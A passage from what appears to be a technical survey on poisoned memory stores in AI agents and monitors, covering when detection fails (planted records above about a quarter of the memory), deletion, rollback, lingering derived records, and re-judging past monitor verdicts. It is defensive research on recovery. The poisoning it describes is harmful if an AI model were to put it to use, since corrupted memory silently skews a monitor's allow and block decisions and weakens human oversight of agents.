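MemAudit also stops working when too much of the memory is bad. On the shopping agent, it eliminated the attack when planted records made up 15% of the memory, but at 24% the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time after the clean-up, more often than before it. Tan and colleagues explain that the planted records support each other at that point and no longer stand out. Even in a large memory, a dozen bad records could exceed that share of the records about one kind of case.

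The method also works only after someone has noticed the harm, so it suits false blocks better than missed harm. Like Wilson's editing, the contradiction test can flag a correct example of a rare harm, so a person should check the list before deleting anything.

### Deletion, rollback and the records left behind

Deleting a single known bad record usually works. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the planted record and repeating the search restored normal behaviour in more than 90% of the affected cases at each of three difficulty levels. Removing every bad record without losing good ones is harder. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked agents to clean up their own poisoned memories in 24 set-ups. On average, the agents removed the bad content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required good memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. A monitor repaired this way could lose the examples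 that had kept its other verdicts correct.

An operator can avoid judging each record by rolling the store back to a copy from before the attack, but this also discards every good record added since. If 2,000 records have entered since the last clean copy and 12 are bad, the operator has to review and restore the other 1,988 or do without them. If the store reliably tracks where each record came from, the operator can delete more selectively. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, scoring 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combined removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. A procedure that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036.

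Deletion and rollback can both miss records that the system wrote from a bad one. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a memory system that turned 2,795 conversation turns into 967 new memories, some of them influenced by earlier ones. Deleting an original leaves these in place, and the text may also survive in backups. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the system write a summary, and then deleted the original message. The agent could still produce the code in about two-thirds of cases. When the system also rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, the agent never recovered the code. But the test had a complete list of the messages used in each summary, which a real system might lack.

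An operator can trace a monitor's derived records only if each one lists its sources. Even then, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a rollback is complete only for the derived records that someone has found.

A memory derived from a bad one can still be correct. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that traces everything that depended on a bad memory but keeps whatever also has independent support. It sets aside unsupported memories that still carry the false information, then reruns only the steps needed to correct the latest answer. This produced a correct answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model planned the repair. However, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language model's repairs, which reran more of the work. The check for support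 is also lenient, because one source not known to be bad is enough to keep a conclusion, even if that source supports only part of it.

### Judging the affected cases again

Cleaning the store corrects future verdicts but not past ones. Wang and colleagues' method, for example, leaves answers from earlier turns unchanged. A monitor may have allowed harmful actions and blocked harmless ones for weeks before anyone noticed, and some of those verdicts may since have been saved as records.

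To find the affected verdicts, the operator needs a log that records each verdict's case, the versions of the store and model, and the records the monitor retrieved. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, similarly recommends linking every action to the records that justified it, so that an operator who finds a bad record can trace it to a limited set of decisions to repair. Suppose an agent took 170,000 actions over 17 days while the store was bad, and the log shows that for 600 of them the monitor retrieved a bad record or one derived from a bad record. The operator can judge those 600 again with the repaired store.

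The log is less helpful if the attacker deleted a good record, because it lists only the records the monitor retrieved. The operator should then restore the record and rejudge every case for which it would have been among the nearest neighbours. If the attacker changed a record's threshold, the operator should recount every vote in which that record was a neighbour.

If the monitor stores its own verdicts, the operator should first remove the doubtful ones, then rejudge those cases from oldest to newest, putting each verdict back only after someone has checked it. Otherwise, a wrong verdict from the first day could still influence the new verdict on a case from the second day.

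Rejudging should not repeat the agent's actions. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes a way to replay an agent's work that only simulates steps with real consequences, so the agent doesn't send the same email twice. If the new verdict is "allow", the operator can tell the user the request may now go ahead. If it is "block" and the agent has already sent the email, the operator can't recall it, but can find out who received the data and warn the people affected.
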